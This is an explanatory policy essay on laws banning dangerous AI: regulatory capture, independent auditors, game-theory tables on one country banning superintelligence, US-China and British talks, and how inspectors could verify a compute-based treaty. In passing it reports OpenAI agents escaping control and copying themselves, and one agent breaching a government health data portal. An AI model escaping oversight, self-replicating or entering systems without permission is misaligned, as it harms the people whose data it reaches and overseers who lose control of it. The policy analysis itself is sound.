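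Without a revenue threshold, the burden on the small company is a thousand times heavier relative to its revenue. SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act both have a threshold, which means no company pays more than about 2% of its revenue. This greatly weakens the accusation that such laws are meant to crush start-ups. However, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue and $10 million in costs. A legislature could avoid this jump by phasing in the duties.

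The threshold matters less for a company that trains frontier models from scratch. If it can raise $1 billion for a training run, another $10 million in fixed costs adds 1%. These costs are a much bigger problem for small firms that adapt other companies' models, so a law that counted those firms as developers would deserve more suspicion.

Special treatment for small companies can also reflect their political influence rather than a win for the public. When the American government allocated rights to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

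A revenue threshold makes sense for duties such as publishing a safety plan, but it would be a serious flaw in a red line, because a company with no revenue could still build a system that escaped. Sobel's bill applies to anyone, regardless of revenue. That is right for a ban, but it means that a small laboratory would need good lawyers to find out whether its work was legal.

### Campaign groups as drafters

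Campaign groups can capture laws too. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value an outcome such as safety more than the public does, and may skew regulation towards it. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. People would rightly have been suspicious if OpenAI had written a bill and found an MP to introduce it.

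ControlAI has clearly acted with intent by Carpenter and Moss's standard, and it states that intent on its website. But no policy has changed yet, because the government does not support the bill. People also disagree about whether the bill would serve the public. American voters preferred guardrails to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which suggests that a group campaigning for a ban may want stricter rules than the public does, though British voters might answer differently.

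ControlAI has no competing AI product to protect, and it published its draft for anyone to criticise, whereas *Time* had to use freedom-of-information requests to get OpenAI's paper. ControlAI's bias is more likely to show in how broadly it defines an offence. A drafter worried about extinction may not think much about security firms, and the draft might criminalise their legitimate work. Before Parliament votes on a bill, it should ask people whose work the bill might accidentally criminalise to read the text.

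Campaigners can also have financial interests in regulation. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety services, and critics said the bill would bring it customers. Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he was giving up his stake. Developers and campaigners are not wholly separate camps either, since Anthropic has provided half of Public First Action's money. HR NEWS (2026) notes in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the side calling for tougher rules has its own donors and "its own transparency problem".

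### What would make capture harder

Independent inspection is the safeguard with the best evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a large experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported falsely that it was just within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

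AI companies that can choose their own auditors are in much the same position as those factories, and legislators could copy the remedy almost exactly. A regulator would collect a fee from each developer, assign the evaluator, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The effect would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because smoke is easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people. The outside organisations now working inside OpenAI lack this protection, however honest they are, because OpenAI invited them.

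A regulator also needs its own experts. Moss and Carpenter cite a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, which found that three American public health agencies were more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers, and that the three had developed their own scientific expertise. With only four agencies, it is hard to know whether expertise produced independence or whether independent agencies found it easier to hire experts. The British AI Security Institute is a promising example, since it could publish its worrying results on Astra without waiting for OpenAI to do so. But it still relies on companies to give it models before release.

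Public records of contacts between companies and officials make capture easier to prove. Researchers used such records to calculate that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023, a figure Wei and colleagues cite. There is less evidence that disclosure changes anyone's behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales, who found that American legislators in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after a journalist had exposed an issue. A register is therefore most useful if reporters read it. It should include draft wording that companies send to officials, since readers can learn little from a meeting's date about what anyone asked for.

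The evidence for limits on job moves is the most mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An AI tester who hoped to work at Anthropic might favor the company in a similar way. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill.

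A long ban on moving to industry would also deter some of the few people qualified to test frontier models. A narrower rule would deter fewer of them by barring evaluators only from companies whose models they had tested, for a year or two after leaving. The government would probably still have to pay evaluators more to accept this.

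## Can one country's prohibition work while others keep building?

A national red line applies only within that country's borders, however well Parliament or Congress writes it. Suppose Parliament passes Sobel's bill, and London-based Google DeepMind moves its most advanced work to California. Britain loses tax revenue and many of the people who know enough to inspect such work. If the Californian project succeeds, an American company owns the result. If the system escapes, people in Britain are in as much danger as before the ban, and their government has less influence over what happens next.

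An American ban would slow the world down more, because so many of the leading developers are American, but the United States would also give up more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop superintelligence, and even they do not think one country can stop it alone. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, instead thinks that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

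The objection applies mainly to development prohibitions. A country that forbids AI from launching its nuclear missiles, or punishes a company whose agents copy themselves without permission, gives its rivals very little advantage. It also benefits from the rule even if no other country adopts one, because its own systems are less likely to escape.

### Does the builder get hurt too?

The case against a lone ban assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to use it. Two tables with illustrative scores show how much depends on this assumption. Each country either holds (enforces a ban) or builds, and each cell gives country A's score first and country B's second.

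In the first table, the builder stays in control of what it builds.

| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by building whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold does little to change the outcome here, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

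Now suppose that any attempt to build has a 20% chance of producing a system that nobody can control, and that every country, including the builder, loses 20 points if that happens. Each country's expected loss is then 4 points whenever anyone builds.

| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B holds, A now does better by holding too. If B builds, A still does slightly better by building, because it faces the danger either way and building gives it a share of the gains. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. An agreement can last in a stag hunt if each side believes the other will keep it. With these numbers, A should hold if it thinks the chance that B will hold is more than one in three.

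The second table applies instead of the first once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. Just above that point, a country needs a lot of trust to hold. At 12%, for example, A should hold only if it is at least 71% sure that B will too. If a race between two builders adds more than five percentage points to the risk from one builder, A does better by holding even while B builds. Self-interest alone would then justify a ban by one country, as long as the risk from a single builder is also above 10%.

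Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat "illusory" because everyone loses a race to superintelligence, but that is true only for leaders who share their view of the danger. A president who put the risk at 5% would still be in the situation the first table describes, and would have good reason to cheat on a treaty he had signed. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 probably did more than any treaty draft to suggest that builders cannot count on staying in control, but nobody knows how much it changed decision-makers' minds.

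### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump has publicly resisted limits on AI. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

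His government has nevertheless begun to talk to China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both, and the next round of talks is due in November. The White House announcement gave no date for opening the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

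Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

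On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more definite, but he gave two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose on its own which truck to hit would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Under both versions, a human need only be involved, so a token approval would be enough. If the two governments write the agreement down, it could become a prohibition on use, like the one on nuclear launch that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, but it would not affect what either country builds.

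China's statements have the same limit. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In these statements, neither he nor Xi promised to stop a Chinese company from building anything. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Leaders who see the contest this way are probably still thinking in terms of the first table.

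### Britain's line in the sand

The British government has refused to back a ban at home while calling for human control abroad. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

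By 30 November Burnham sounded much more like the people who had written to him. He told a committee of MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand", and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
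- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is yet a red line. The second and third are duties to disclose and to accept inspection, and the fourth is an aspiration. The first could become a development prohibition if governments agreed that nobody may build a system that people cannot stop, but it could just as easily become a duty to try hard to keep systems stoppable. Burnham wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A summit a year away is rather late if he is right that the tipping point is near, though the AI Security Institute, whose advice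 prompted his warning, says that it is "highly uncertain" how fast AI will progress.

### Will governments meet the Global Call's deadline?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. At the start of December, they had not reached one and were not negotiating one that they could finish by then.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers only non-military AI and cannot make binding rules. Its first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a promise of a binding accord. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced voluntary commitments. The G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards for discussion before then.

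The closest governments have come to a shared prohibition is Biden and Xi's statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call's organisers count this as an agreed principle, but nothing enforces it. Campaigners worry most about systems that could escape human control, and governments have agreed only to continue discussing those.

### How inspectors could check a treaty

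The stag hunt shows that inspection matters because it gives each country a reason to believe the other is complying. MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to show how this could work for superintelligence. China and the United States would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and the limits would depend on how much computation a developer uses.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
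|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. The pause in the Sanders bill begins at ten times the draft's upper limit, and both downloadable models that copied themselves in Shanghai took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. The coalition could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

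1. Each country counts its chips. Within 120 days it must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared buildings. It gives the coalition a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.
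3. Inspectors stay at the declared data centres. They watch through cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also require slow connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster ones than running it.
4. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer hands over its code and gives inspectors access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
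5. Anyone who reports a hidden project gets legal protection. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts do not bind her, and member countries offer asylum to her and her family.

Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster that small is not much of a threat. A medium-sized cluster is a greater concern. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. On their assumptions about speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass the limit in 12 days but need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in S. 2938. A violator could therefore break the treaty quickly but would struggle to catch up with the largest existing models, at least with today's methods.

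Suppose a technician at a Chinese military laboratory sees 1,000 unregistered chips and reports them. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which would oblige China to open the site within 24 hours. But the draft requires the coalition's executive council to approve the inspection by consensus, and the council's first two members are the United States and China. China could block the inspection, as the United States could if the laboratory were in Nevada. Each government would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

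Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to foreign inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and interview researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison supports the treaty only if the treaty works, since a failed one could bring the surveillance without preventing superintelligence.

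### Open models and cheaper training

No treaty can recall a model that developers have already downloaded. MIRI's draft therefore limits further training of such models to 10²³ operations, which is meant only to stop people from improving them much. DeepSeek's distillation of a Qwen model in 2025 would have stayed under that limit, even though it made the model far better at mathematics.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. The draft relies on this assumption about existing models, which is going out of date. Anthropic now says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. If that is even roughly right, inspectors would also have to monitor the work of models already in use, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive.

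The fall in the computation needed for training is a bigger problem still. If training keeps getting about three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in about a week, without telling an inspector. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers.

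For this reason the draft would also forbid research that makes training more efficient. Checking compliance with that ban would be harder than counting chips. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview, but a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to today's methods without anyone noticing. A treaty limited to chips might last for a few years, but a longer one would need governments to enforce limits on research too.

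### Acting without a treaty

ControlAI wants countries to begin with national bans. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, proposes that these countries then make agreements with one another, use the West's hold over advanced chips to check compliance, and deter everyone else. He does not want a global regulator. He argues that politics can move fast once leaders understand the danger, and points out that the 70 parliamentarians signed their letter within days of an Anthropic engineer's public resignation.

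In a stag hunt, it is sensible for a country to ban superintelligence at home first, because the ban gives other countries some evidence that it will refrain from building it. A British ban would have limited influence, however, because Britain has fewer frontier developers to restrain than the United States or China. Legislators worried about going first could pass a ban that takes effect only when named rivals adopt an equivalent one. Each country would then have its law ready, and none would have to stop alone. But such a law would restrict no one until its condition was met.

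Export controls are meant to slow rivals without limiting anyone at home. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It now requires licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

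Such controls could lengthen the six months that an American pause might buy, which would make a pause less risky for Washington. But they encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because China is building its own supply, though he thinks the country is many years behind. A separate Chinese supply chain would make chips much harder to count under MIRI's treaty. And if the United States slows China down while American companies continue at full speed, Chinese leaders have little reason to believe the aim is safety.

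In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggested relying on fear of sabotage. They expect that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with attacks on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It needs no treaty and little trust. If the threat cut a lone builder's score in the first table from 5 to below 3, even leaders who did not fear an accident would have a reason to hold when their rival held.

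The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in important ways. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but a government would have to guess when a rival's training run had become a bid for dominance. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere. A government might also use the threat of sabotage to protect its own companies' lead, or attack too late because the decisive work was happening in an ordinary-looking building. The side under attack could take the sabotage for the start of a war.

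Escaped agents would add to that danger. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. If an agent broke into a Chinese data centre while both governments were threatening sabotage, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the breach was an accident. The new incident channel could help a great deal, but the China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, which is far too long for a hotline.
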